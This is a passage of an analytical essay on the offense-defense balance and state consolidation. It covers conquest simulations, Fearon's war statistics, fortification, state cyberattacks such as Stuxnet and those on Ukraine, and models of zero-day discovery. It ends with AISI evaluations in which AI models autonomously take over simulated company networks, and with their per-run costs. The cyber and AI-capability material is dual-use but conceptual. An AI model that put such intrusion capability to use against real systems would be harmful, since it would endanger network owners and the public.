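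| Most subordinates a village can have | 5, 6, 7 | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Another 7% of the variation in size comes from the interaction between decisiveness and time in power, which might not have shown up if the inputs had been changed one at a time. A single polity sometimes held the whole map, for up to 35% of a run, but only when decisiveness was 2.

The decisiveness exponent affects more than combat in this model, which complicates what looks like strong support for the looser form of the hypothesis. For a polity twice as strong as its weakest neighbor, raising the exponent from 1 to 2 increases the chance of winning from 67% to 80%. The polity also becomes more likely to attack, because the probability of an attack is proportional to the estimated chance of success. It loses 40% less in a victory, since the model assigns smaller losses to likelier outcomes, and chiefs can put down rebellions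 more easily. The 39.8% therefore reflects the combined effect of changes in combat, willingness to attack, war losses and internal control.

When a chief dies, a random number of subordinate villages become independent without a fight. The chief's time in power therefore affects how long large polities last, and its effect is almost three times that of decisiveness. The ranges somewhat favor time in power, which varies by a factor of four, while decisiveness varies only by a factor of two. Gavrilets and his coauthors conclude that stable polities need an accepted way of choosing the next ruler.

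Every polity in these runs follows the same rule for deciding whether to attack. It considers only its weakest neighbor, and it weighs its chance of success against the losses it expects and its exhaustion from recent wars. Since the rule never changes, the study can't rank its effect against those of the other inputs.

The simulated chiefdoms can be compared only roughly with the archaeological record. The ten most significant chiefdoms in a simulation run last less than 55 years on average when decisiveness is 1, and less than 68 years when it is 2. The archaeologist David Hally estimated that the best-understood chiefly centers in Georgia, in the southeastern United States, were in use for 75 to 100 years, but his methods could hardly detect shorter periods. A study of 35 mounds across the region found an average of 183 years.

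### Taking away Europe's mountains

In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues simulated conquest on a map of the real world to find out why China tended to unify and Europe didn't. The map has 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometers, about a day's walk. Each hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BCE, and the simulation runs to 1500 CE in steps of five years. Wars break out by chance, more often on fertile land, and the winner takes one hexagon from the loser. Border hexagons can also secede.

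If state $i$ fights state $j$, it wins with probability

$$\frac{Y_i}{(Y_i + Y_j)(1 + T)}$$

where $Y_i$ and $Y_j$ are the total productivity of each state's land, and $T$ measures how difficult the terrain and climate are. On flat land with a mild climate, $T$ is 0. Ruggedness alone brings it to 2 for a hexagon at the 90th percentile. The economists chose this value from Trevor Dupuy's military statistics, which suggest that fighting from behind obstacles roughly doubles a defender's strength.

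Dividing by $1 + T$ has a different effect from doubling the defender's strength, though. The table compares the two for an attacker trying to take a hexagon.

| Attacker's strength relative to the defender's | Flat land | Rugged land in this model | Flat land, defender's strength doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| 9 | 90% | 30% | 82% |

Mountains in this model mostly slow conquest down. Even an overwhelming attacker takes a rugged hexagon at most a third of the time, but it can try again in later wars, and the terrain cuts the weaker side's chances by the same factor.

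This simulation sets decisiveness to 1. In the model of Dziubiński and colleagues, neither side gains on average at that value, because each ruler stakes his whole kingdom and the richer one has more to lose. In this simulation each side stakes only one hexagon, so a state with nine times its rival's strength grows, winning nine hexagons for every one it loses.

To measure the result, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues square each state's share of a region's hexagons and add up the squares. The index is 1 if one state holds everything and 0.2 if five states hold equal parts. They ran each version of the model 30 times:

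| What the economists changed | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The index passes 0.5 around 500 CE and approaches 1 by 1500 | The index is still about 0.2 in 1500 |
| No climate obstacles | Unifies faster than Europe | More unified by 1500 than in the original version |
| No obstacles from terrain, climate or sea | Unifies first | Unifies a few centuries later |
| Equally productive land everywhere | Almost the same as in the original version | Almost the same as in the original version |
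| No obstacles and equally productive land | Unifies at about the same pace as Europe | Unifies at about the same pace as China |

The economists conclude that topography is sufficient but not necessary to explain the contrast between China and Europe. This is true of the speed of unification, since China still unifies faster when the obstacles are removed but the land differs in productivity. In these runs, however, Europe remains divided only with the obstacles in place. Removing them produces an empire instead of several medium-sized states, with no change in how states behave.

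That is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis, but removing the mountains also eliminates secession, because a hexagon's chance of seceding in the model is proportional to $T$. Europe might therefore unify because conquest gets easier or because empires stop breaking up. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues deliberately kept secession rare. A state holding all of Europe would lose about 90 hexagons to secession every 250 years, or 7% of its territory, while a state holding all of China would lose less than 2%. A simulation that flattened the land for conquest but kept the original secession rates would show how much each effect contributes.

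The results also depend on where the obstacles are. China's mountains lie mostly outside the large, fertile northern plain, where a conqueror can grow before he has to cross them. Europe's mountains separate several productive regions of similar size. Averaging the difficulty of the terrain over each region would miss this difference and lead us to expect China to be more divided. More than 33% of China proper (the agricultural land south of the Great Wall and east of Tibet) lies above 1,000 meters, compared with about 6% of Europe. A single offense-defense balance for a whole system can therefore be misleading, even if the balance at each border matters a great deal.

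### How far this simulation tests decision rules

Unlike Gavrilets and his coauthors, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues changed one part of the rule for fighting. In the original version, a hexagon in conflict is more likely to fight a productive neighbor than a poor one. In one alternative, it fights the neighbor whose conquest offers its state the highest expected gain. In another, it picks a neighbor at random. China unifies faster than Europe in both cases, and two more versions with transport costs give similar results.

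So the obstacles matter more than the choice of target, at least for the contrast between Europe and China. But the rules for choosing a target cover a narrow range, since no state can decide to stay at peace, wait until it is stronger, or help a victim. Results from EARTH and the alliance models suggest these choices are the most likely to keep a system plural.

The economists left out alliances and other strategic choices because including them would have made the simulation too slow to run. They expect such choices would strengthen their results. In Europe, several states of similar size could combine against whichever threatened to dominate. In third-century China, the kingdoms of Wu and Shu allied against Wei, but could resist only until Wei mobilized the resources of the northern plain. After that, weaker states had more reason to join the strongest than to oppose it. Dziubiński and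 colleagues similarly found that a defensive alliance can fail against a ruler who holds more than half of all resources.

If this conjecture is right, geography helps determine which decision rules states adopt. Comparing obstacles and rules as separate causes would then understate the obstacles' effect, because part of that effect would come from their influence on the rules. Nobody has tested this in the simulation, though, and England's choice to support the weaker side in Europe suggests that geography allows more than one policy.

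### Different explanations for the same maps

A close match with history doesn't prove that a simulation has the right causes. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) used a model of cultural evolution to predict where and when the largest societies would appear. In Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues' summary of the explanation, warfare intensified near the Eurasian steppe and favored societies with the traits needed to hold large states together. The spread of military technology is central to this account.

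The model by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues leaves out improvements in military technology but still produces a unified China and a divided Europe. Adding the steppe makes China unify slightly faster but doesn't change the main result. The two models don't directly contradict each other, since one predicts where large states arise and the other predicts how many states divide a region. Still, a researcher who looked at only one might conclude that weapons were essential or that they weren't, depending on the model.

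In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World*, Bennett (2022) simulated Afro-Eurasian states and matched the historical record accurately only by including several regional advances in military and agricultural efficiency. He treats these advances as contingent, meaning they could have come elsewhere or at other times, and his model can test the effects of changing their place, size and timing. But when one region makes an advance before its rivals, this also changes their relative strength, so the advance's effect doesn't have to come from a general advantage for attackers.

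Estimates of how long China was unified differ. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite a count of 1,142 unified years out of the 2,132 from 221 BCE to 1911, or 54%. Levine and Modica's count, which covers about a century more, gives 72%. Treating the whole extra century as unified would raise the lower figure only to 56%, so most of the gap must come from different definitions of "unified". By either count, China broke apart repeatedly, whereas in the simulation it becomes steadily more unified. The model captures the contrast with Europe better than it captures China's own cycles of unity and division.

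### Measuring the balance without counting conquests

Simulations can set the offense-defense balance, but statistical studies have to infer it from the historical record. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) argues that it is almost hopeless to measure the balance of a whole system by looking at weapons and doctrines, because several innovations usually arrive together, some favoring offense and others defense. In the nineteenth century, for example, railways moved armies faster while breech-loading rifles increased firepower. Supply also affected the balance. Before governments organized military supply properly, a king had to pay his army at home but could let it live off plunder abroad, which made attack relatively cheaper at a time when defense had the advantage in most other respects. Louis XIV gave this saving as a reason to send his troops into Spanish territory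 in 1667.

One state's lead in using a weapon is also easy to mistake for an offensive advantage. Fearon suggests that Germany's innovation with tanks in the 1930s may have changed the balance of *power* more than the offense-defense balance. Many writers have said that tanks favored attackers in that decade, but Germany understood their use better than its opponents did. On the Cold War front in Europe, where both sides had learned to use tanks, the conventional view was that defense had the advantage.

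He instead looks at the wars themselves. Defense has the advantage if wars between roughly equal opponents are long and indecisive, and offense has it if they are short and settled by a few battles. Van Evera proposed a similar measure in his 1984 dissertation, the share of the warring states' territory that changes hands.

In 1984, the political scientist Jack Levy pointed out that if we infer the offense-defense balance from the results of wars, using it to predict whether aggressors succeed is circular. He considered it legitimate, however, to use such a measure to predict how often wars occur.

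This objection is more serious for consolidation than for the causes of war, because consolidation consists largely of successful conquests. If a historian calls a period offense-dominant *because* states conquered each other's territory, the claim that offense dominance leads to consolidation can hardly be false.

One way to avoid this circularity is to measure the balance from force ratios. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Charles Glaser proposed asking how much superiority a particular attacker would need against a particular defender, as military planners do. This gives a separate answer for each pair of states, and they gave up the idea of a single balance for the whole system. That may not be a great loss for studying consolidation, given how much the location of Europe's mountains mattered.

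Fearon doubts that anyone can judge whether weapons favor offense or defense without relying on wars in which armies used them. But the argument needn't be circular if the evidence comes from earlier wars, because predictions based on those wars can fail, as those based on Bismarck's wars did in 1914. A historian could estimate the balance from the wars of one generation and check that estimate against the number of states that disappeared in the next.

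Adams (2003), in *Attack and Conquer?*, starts from technology instead. She describes how technology can make offense, defense or deterrence dominant, and tests whether this explains attack and conquest among great powers and nuclear states from 1800 to 1997. She finds that the technological argument is "a significant predictor of both conquest and attack." This is the most direct statistical support for the strict form of the hypothesis. Testing attack and conquest separately is useful because they don't always occur together.

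Statistical significance means that a pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. It doesn't show how large an effect is, or whether it is larger than the effects of alliances and other decision rules. Great powers and nuclear states are also unusual cases for a study of consolidation, since most states that disappear through consolidation are small.

### Rarer wars when conquest was easier

Fearon compares two periods, using Levy's data on wars involving great powers. From 1648 to 1789, sieges dominated warfare and decisive victories were rare. From 1815 to 1913, armies were larger and faster, and wars often ended after a few battles. He therefore classifies the later period as more favorable to offense, so it should have had more wars if offensive advantages make war more likely.

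| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 32, or 0.22 per year | 18, or 0.18 per year |
| Their median length | 4 years | 0.8 years |
| Their average battle deaths among great powers | 152,070 | 38,620 |
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20, or 0.14 per year | 4, or 0.04 per year |
| Their median length | 6 years | 0.4 years |

The contrast is even larger when the length of the wars is also counted. Multiplying the number of wars by their average length gives about 1.2 wars involving a great power under way at a typical moment in the earlier period, and about 0.2 in the later one.

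At the earlier rate, the later period would have had about 14 wars between great powers instead of four, so chance is a poor explanation. But this essentially compares the periods before and after a single upheaval, the French Revolution and Napoleon's wars, which changed much more than the offense-defense balance. Great-power wars had also been getting rarer since 1495. Fearon considers it possible that offensive advantages do cause war but that other factors outweighed them.

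He prefers a version of the argument that Van Evera criticized, in which a stronger offense makes leaders more careful because both total victory and total defeat become more likely. In his example, two risk-averse rulers value territory by its square root. If war gives each an even chance of everything or nothing, it is worth as much to a ruler as a guaranteed 25% of the territory, so both prefer peace as long as each gets at least that much. If a third of wars end in an even split instead, war is less risky, and each ruler demands at least 32%. The range of divisions that both prefer to war shrinks from 25–75% to 32–68%.

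Rulers had more to fear from war after Napoleon. Fearon finds no major-power monarch who lost his throne after a war between 1648 and the French Revolution. For 1815 to 1975, he cites a study in which 18.8% of regimes that went to war fell violently during the war or within three years of its end. The figure was 29.5% for those that lost and 44% for those that lost a war they had started. Weapons don't explain all of the increase, because monarchs now also had to justify their wars to their own people.

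Major powers that started wars won about 53% of them in the eighteenth century and 74% in the nineteenth. Fearon takes this as a sign that leaders had begun to demand better odds before attacking, which in the models means a higher threshold in their decision rule. But attackers should also win more often if attacking gets easier, even if leaders are no more careful. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the success rate alone, though the fall in the number of wars makes greater caution more plausible.

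Consolidation depends on both how often states fight and how often a war eliminates a state. Suppose that one century has 20 wars, of which 5% eliminate a state, and the next has five, of which 40% do. The number of states eliminated rises from one to two even though war has become much rarer. Something like this may have happened in the nineteenth century, when the Italian war of 1859 and Prussia's wars of 1866 and 1870 helped replace many small states with a unified Italy and a unified Germany. Fearon's evidence therefore counts strongly against the claim that easy conquest leads to frequent war, but much less against the claim that it leads to consolidation.

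### What favors the defender at home

Fearon also reports evidence for the usual view. Of 67 interstate wars since 1815, 59 (88%) were between states that shared a border or were separated by less than 150 miles of water. Distance makes attack harder, as it does in Cederman's simulations. But neighbors also have more to quarrel about, so distance may not explain the whole pattern.

The absence of war between major powers since nuclear weapons arrived also fits the usual view, because conquering a nuclear state is nearly impossible. It fits Fearon's explanation equally well, because nuclear weapons make the worst outcome of a war far worse. This could reconcile Fearon's findings with those of Adams, whose period includes the nuclear age but not the frequent wars before 1789.

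A state that is safe at home may fight more elsewhere. Britain had the English Channel to protect it, yet it fought in 19 wars between 1816 and 1980, as many as Russia and three fewer than France. Germany, with much more exposed borders, fought in fewer than half as many as Britain. Fearon's explanation is that Britain, France and Russia could fight at the edges of their empires without risking an enemy army in their capitals. A defensive advantage can thus protect an empire's center while the empire expands.

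Van Evera reviewed history since 1815 and found that war was more common when offense had the advantage. According to Fearon, he found this only because he counted diplomacy as part of the balance. Van Evera's argument relies mostly on Britain's policy of opposing would-be conquerors before 1870 and Bismarck's diplomacy afterwards. Van Evera wrote that diplomatic arrangements had probably shaped the balance in Europe "as much as military arrangements, if not more so." If we count those policies as decision rules, his evidence supports the importance of rules at least as much as the importance of military technology.

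The effects of technology and diplomacy are hard to separate in real history, because diplomacy may respond to technology. States that think conquest is easy have more reason to join together against an aggressor, while states that trust their defenses may leave that to others, as in Fearon's example of the 1930s. The correlation between technology and conquest could then be weak even if technology matters, since alliances would offset part of its effect.

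### The cannon and the fortress

In the late fifteenth century, artillery became powerful enough to threaten the walls that had protected towns and castles. Over the next two centuries, builders responded with the *trace italienne*, an Italian fortress design whose low, thick walls and angled bastions could withstand bombardment and let defenders fire along every approach. According to Fearon, by the time of Louis XIV and his engineer Vauban, improvements in fortification had more than offset those in artillery.

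A fortress protected land beyond its walls, because an army that marched past it left its supply lines open to attack. If the army left troops behind to watch the garrison, it had fewer for the rest of the campaign, and a full siege took a lot of time and money. Most generals felt lucky to win one or two sieges in a year. Frederick the Great wrote that even the greatest advantages would bring a prince only "some small city on the frontier" or land that wouldn't repay its cost.

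Historians disagree about why defense became so strong. The military historian Michael Howard dates its advantage from about 1525 and credits much of it to firepower, especially muskets. Gunpowder therefore helped both sides, so it is hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Others emphasize the difficulty of supplying large armies whose soldiers would desert if their officers let them forage. Martin van Creveld, who studied military supply, replied that armies of the time could march quickly but had little reason to, since they would still have to besiege the next fortress.

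The political effects are even less certain. The political scientist Ted Hopf compared Europe in 1495–1521 and 1521–1559 and found that war was about equally common in both periods. He argued that this was because the offense-defense balance had not changed. But if Howard's date is right, the balance shifted strongly toward defense near the start of the later period, with little effect on how often wars occurred.

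Gilpin's view of offensive innovations and Levine and Modica's view of the cannon have opposite implications for the number of states. Fortresses could in principle have preserved small states, and one historian of the eighteenth century thought that small countries could still survive against large ones. But walls and garrisons are expensive, so they protect those who can pay for them. Small states aren't necessarily poor, and the political scientist Scott Abramson has argued that wealth allowed Venice and the Dutch Republic to survive for centuries. Poland was larger than either, yet its neighbors divided it among themselves at the end of the eighteenth century, when defense supposedly still had the advantage.

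The disagreement can't be settled with the simulation by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, because it ends in 1500, just as the new artillery was coming into use. Tilly's figures for the decline in the number of Europe's political units span both the age of fortresses and the age of mass armies. Counts at several dates in between would be more useful. If fortresses protected small states, the decline should have slowed after they spread and sped up again once Napoleon's armies had shown how to win without a long series of sieges.

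## What cyberattacks between states can and cannot take

In the models and wars discussed so far, states fought over land, and the winner could occupy what it took. A cyberattack, an attempt to exploit someone else's computer systems, needs no army and isn't stopped by mountains. But breaking into a ministry's network doesn't give the attacker control of the ministry. Whether cyberattacks could lead to consolidation depends on the resources each side uses or loses and on what the attacker gains.

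### Where each side's costs fall

An attacker first finds a flaw in software or in the way people use it. The attacker then uses the flaw to gain access, stays inside unnoticed for as long as necessary, and finally acts, for example by copying files or shutting down a machine. Attacker and defender both spend money at each stage.

| Stage | What the attacker pays for | What the defender pays for |
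|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Skilled people who search for mistakes | Checking software before release, finding and fixing flaws afterwards |
| Gaining access | Reaching a vulnerable machine or tricking someone who uses it | Restricting connections, installing fixes on every machine |
| Keeping access | Staying hidden, sometimes for months | Monitoring the network |
| Causing an effect | Learning how the target works | Backups, spare equipment, manual controls |

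The usual argument that offense takes fewer resources than defense concerns the first two rows. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations*, gives two main reasons: modern networks are complex, and the attacker chooses the time and method while the defender must secure against every type of attack. If a network has 500 flaws and the defender has a 99% chance of closing each one, the chance of closing them all is less than 1%, and an attacker may need only one remaining flaw.

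In the later rows, the attacker must avoid every mistake. If an operation takes ten steps and the defender has a 20% chance of noticing each, the attacker has only about an 11% chance of finishing unnoticed. Schneier himself thinks the balance is more even for military operations than for the internet in general, since government cyberattacks don't come without warning. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), scholars lean toward thinking offense has the advantage, but there is no consensus.

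The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argued in *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015) that deceiving people online is easy, and that this is often mistaken for attacking being easy. Hackers depend on deception, because a defender who recognizes them can lock them out. They therefore have to hold back against complex targets, where one mistake can expose the operation. Defenders can deceive too, for example by planting false documents or setting up a fake server and watching who breaks into it. A thief who can't tell real blueprints from fake ones has to work harder and still learns less.

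### What Stuxnet cost

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that an offense-defense balance makes sense only for a particular operation between particular adversaries, not for cyberspace as a whole. She compares the operation's value minus its cost for the attacker with the same difference for the defender. Skilled labor makes up most of the cost on both sides, so a well-managed organization can shift the balance toward defense. It can check software for common errors before using it, and it has full access to its own systems, while an attacker has only a few ways in. Slayton attributes offense's apparent advantage mainly to defenders' poor management and attackers' simpler goals.

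Her main example is Stuxnet, malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and was probably the work of the United States and Israel. It used four zero days in Windows, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers and users. But the main expense was intelligence. To damage the centrifuges covertly, the attackers had to know how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure inside them. Engineers often pass on such knowledge without writing it down, so spies on the ground had to gather it.

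Slayton concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran. Judged by cost alone, defense seems to have had a large advantage. But Iran's spending didn't stop the attack. The Cato Institute, a think tank, estimates that Stuxnet destroyed as much as 10% of Iran's centrifuge capacity. So we can't use this comparison to estimate what a successful defense would have cost.

The attack may still have seemed worth the cost. Slayton thinks it delayed Iran's nuclear program by less than three months, but that the program mattered far more to both sides than the money they spent attacking or defending it. A government that cares enough about a target may therefore attack it even when defense costs less.

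*Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay 2013) contains a conclusion that matters more for consolidation. Lindsay argues that turning a software flaw into a weapon takes so much skill and preparation that cyber capabilities slightly increase the power of stronger states over weaker ones. If so, cyber capabilities, like decisiveness, would favor the stronger side rather than the attacker. But Stuxnet is a single case, and the accounts of the governments involved remain secret. Lindsay has also since come to treat Stuxnet as one of many campaigns over two decades, according to the Hertie School's announcement of a later talk. If those campaigns shared spies, tools and stolen documents, it is hard to say how much skill and preparation any one of them took.

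### Stealing, disrupting and controlling

Cyberattacks have at least three different kinds of effects, and only some of them leave the attacker with anything it can keep.

| Effect | What the attacker gains | What the owner loses | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing information | A copy | Secrecy, and any lead that depended on it | The copy is permanent, though it goes out of date |
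| Disrupting a system | Nothing directly | The use of the system | Until the owner repairs or replaces it |
| Controlling a system | The use of the system | The use of it, or the ability to trust it | Until the owner notices and can shut the attacker out |

Chinese spies copied the blueprints of the American F-35 fighter jet, but the United States still had the blueprints and the jets. In a conquest, the loser's province becomes the winner's. Theft can also work against consolidation when the weaker state steals. If South has 100 units of power to North's 200 and reaches 120 by copying North's weapons, the ratio of North's power to South's falls from 2 to 1.67. If the stronger state is better at stealing, the gap widens instead.

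Money is an important exception. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The thieves gained what the exchange lost, so returns to conquest can be high for assets like these even though nobody occupies any land. Hackers can't take a state's factories, farms or population this way.

Disruption gives the attacker no new resources, but it can help an army take territory. In Cederman's draft simulation, a state that outnumbers its neighbor by 2 to 1 at the border has less than a 1% chance of attacking when it considers doing so. If a cyberattack puts a tenth of the neighbor's forces out of action, the ratio rises to 2.22 and the chance to about 62%. The army still has to take the territory itself, and it has to move before the neighbor recovers.

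Repeated disruption could do more. *Cyber Warfare*, from the Washington military-strategy think tank CSBA, points out that many short attacks on critical infrastructure could impose very large, long-term costs. A state might have to accept the economic losses, rebuild its infrastructure to withstand attacks, or stop relying on it. In a conquest model, this would be like a war loss that only the victim suffers, so its neighbors would grow stronger relative to it. That could lead to consolidation, but the attacker would have to keep finding new ways in as the victim fixed the old ones.

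Taking control of computers is the closest that cyberattacks come to conquest. Criminals hijack thousands of computers and use them much as an empire uses its provinces. But hijacked computers are hard to keep, because the owner usually has physical possession of them and can unplug them, reinstall the software or operate the equipment by hand. Suppose conquering a province takes 20 units of resources and the province yields 1 unit a month. The conqueror recovers the 20 units after 20 months. If hijacking a system takes and yields the same amounts, but the owner wipes it after three months, the attacker recovers only 3 of the 20 units.

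No state is known to have lost its independence or permanently stopped functioning because of a cyberattack. Few of the cyber operations from 2000 to 2016 in an analysis published by the Cato Institute were even intended to have a dramatic, decisive effect. Decisive attacks may have been too difficult, or states may have been avoiding war altogether. Lindsay observed that cyber options are most attractive when deterrence is intact, so we can't rule out from peacetime data that states would do much more damage in a war for survival.

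### Cyberattacks and conquest in Ukraine

Russia's war against Ukraine is a harder test, because Russia has tried to conquer territory and had years of experience attacking Ukrainian networks. In December 2015, hackers took remote control of operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Control of physical infrastructure is the effect of a cyberattack that most resembles conquest. The hackers' control lasted a few hours, until workers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand.

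About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat and used by Ukraine's military. The damage spread well beyond Ukraine, and a German manufacturer lost remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines. The timing was close to ideal for opening an invasion, but Russian forces failed to take Kyiv, and Ukraine began using Starlink, another satellite network, within days.

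In December 2023, hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million subscribers. According to Ukraine's security service, they had been inside the network since at least May. Customers lost service for days, but the company rebuilt its systems. An attack on that scale shows the victim where to look, so the hackers gave up their months of access for a single disruption. Hackers who destroy a network usually destroy their own foothold in it, so they can't use it as a base for the next attack, as an army can use a captured town.

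Another attack in December 2024 shut down state registers, including those that record who owns property. Real estate sales stopped, and restoring the registers took weeks. Nobody gained property through the attack, because wiping a record of ownership doesn't transfer the property. Ukraine had also changed its law shortly before the invasion so that it could store government data abroad, out of reach of missiles and troops.

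By 2025, Russia occupied roughly a fifth of Ukraine, all of which its troops had captured. After they took the city of Kherson in 2022, internet providers there had to route their traffic through Russian networks, so capturing the territory also gave Russia control of the network. Missiles and drones also did far more lasting damage to Ukraine's power grid than hackers did.

This is good evidence that cyberattacks are a poor substitute for an army, but weaker evidence about how much they can do. Ukraine had been defending itself against Russian hackers since 2014, and foreign governments and technology companies helped it. Outsiders are therefore part of the explanation, as they are in Levine and Modica's account of why Europe stayed divided. A poorer or more isolated country might have recovered more slowly. Russia could also bomb what it wanted to disable, so it had less reason to use its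 best cyber capabilities.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Even if the balance favors attackers today, it may shift as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that a common definition of the balance assumes a constant ratio. Under that definition, an attacker who needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million would need $6 million to beat one who has spent $2 million. They argue that greater investment by both sides often helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

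They show this for ground invasions before turning to software. In one example, a front has ten points, each with room for one unit of force from each side. An attacker needs a local superiority of 2 to 1 to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates. With one unit on each side, 0.8 units get through. With two or three units each, 1.2 get through, and with four, 0.8 do. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point and nothing gets through.

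A state's size could affect how easily its territory can be conquered. If a square state doubles the length of its sides, it has four times the land but only twice the border, so if its forces grow with its land, it can defend each kilometer of border twice as densely. Large states might therefore become harder to invade as they grow, at least for each other, but a small neighbor would not get this protection.

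For software, Garfinkel and Dafoe count zero days. Let a system have $N$ flaws. The attacker finds $A$ of them and the defender finds $D$, each at random. A flaw that the defender finds is useless to the attacker, so when neither has found more than $N$, the attacker can expect

$$A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

usable flaws. The next table uses a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws found by the defender | Usable flaws if the attacker finds equally many | Flaws the attacker must find to expect one usable one |
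|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 75 | 19 | 4 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | No number is enough |

When both sides have found few flaws, they have mostly found different ones, so extra effort gives the attacker more usable flaws. After the halfway point, most of the attacker's discoveries are no longer usable because the defender has found them too. If each side has found 90 of the 100 flaws, they share at least 80, so the attacker has at most 10 it can use.

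If one flaw is enough for an attack, the defender gains the advantage more slowly than the middle column suggests. When each side has found 90 flaws, the attacker almost certainly has at least one it can use. When each has found 99, the attacker still has a 99% chance of having one. The chance falls to zero only when the defender finds the last flaw. Finding most of the flaws therefore protects a defender much better against attacks that need many flaws, or a particular one, than against attacks that can use any of them.

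### What the defender's advantage depends on

In their simplest version, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are independent. If both sides use similar tools, they will find more of the same flaws, which helps the defender. With 50 found on each side, the attacker has 25 usable flaws if the discoveries are independent, 10 if 40 of them overlap, and none if they are identical. If the two sides search different parts of the software, all 50 are usable. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools might produce more overlap than human researchers do, which could offset some of the attacker's early gains from automation.

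The supply of flaws must also run out. Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, couldn't rule out that people find flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate over long periods, so his data gave no clear sign that the supply was running out. If a system has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 100 at random, the attacker can expect to have 99 that the defender missed, and doubling both efforts raises that to 196. Developers also add flaws when they add features. A defender who finds 15 a month while developers introduce 20 falls further behind every month.

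Defenders may never be able to cover everything against some attacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example is missile defense. If each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time, two of ten missiles get through, and with ten times as many missiles and interceptors, 20 do. They leave phishing, which tricks people into giving attackers access, for future research. A company can't permanently fix its employees' judgment the way it can fix a flaw in its software.

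Finding a flaw also helps the defender only if it gets fixed, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses in restating the argument. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula treats discovery as an immediate cure. We can relax this by letting a share $u$ of the flaws that the defender has found remain open. If both sides find $x$ flaws, the attacker can then use

$$x\left(1 - (1-u)\frac{x}{N}\right)$$

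With 100 flaws in total, this gives:

| Flaws found by each side | All fixed immediately | 20% left open | 50% left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

If at least half of the known flaws stay open, the number of usable flaws never falls as both sides search harder, so the balance never shifts in the defender's favor. The speed of repair varies widely. Kenna Security, which sells tools for managing software flaws, reports in *Prioritization to Prediction v7* that organizations took about 22 days to reach a certain stage of repair for Google and Microsoft products and about 900 days for Linux and SAP software. Defenders stayed ahead of attackers in all 24 months studied for Google and Microsoft products, but in only three of those months for Siemens and WordPress.

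*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reached a similar view with other models. It found that better tools for finding flaws may help attackers more than defenders, and that automatically writing attack code helps attackers more than automatically writing fixes helps defenders. Installing fixes faster could have a larger effect than either kind of automation. A state's cyber defense may therefore depend more on how quickly its hospitals and power companies update their systems than on its best researchers.

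The offense-defense balance also depends on policy, even when software and spending stay the same. States often use the same software as their rivals, so an intelligence agency that discovers a flaw must either report it or keep it secret for an attack. Slayton warns that secrecy leaves the agency's own country exposed. Suppose two states use a system with 100 flaws and each finds 50 at random. If both report everything they find and the developer promptly fixes it, about 75 flaws disappear and neither state has one to use. If both keep their discoveries secret and leave the flaws unfixed, each has 50 to use against the other.

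## Measured AI cyber offense and defense

In tests, AI models can now take over whole simulated company networks without human help. They can also find and repair software flaws for defenders. But researchers have measured the attacker's costs much better than the defender's, partly because nobody was defending the networks in the best-known tests.

### Attacks on an undefended network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines in four sections, and taking it over requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model being tested starts with access to the network and works alone.

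In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version was also the first model to take over "Cooling Tower", a network with industrial control systems, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

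AI providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. A run with the full budget of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, neither of which ever finished. Suppose a model that can finish costs five times as much per run. Each success would then cost about $1,400 on average if the model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, or about $700 if it succeeds in 6 of 10. The human expert would cost $2,000 at $100 an hour.

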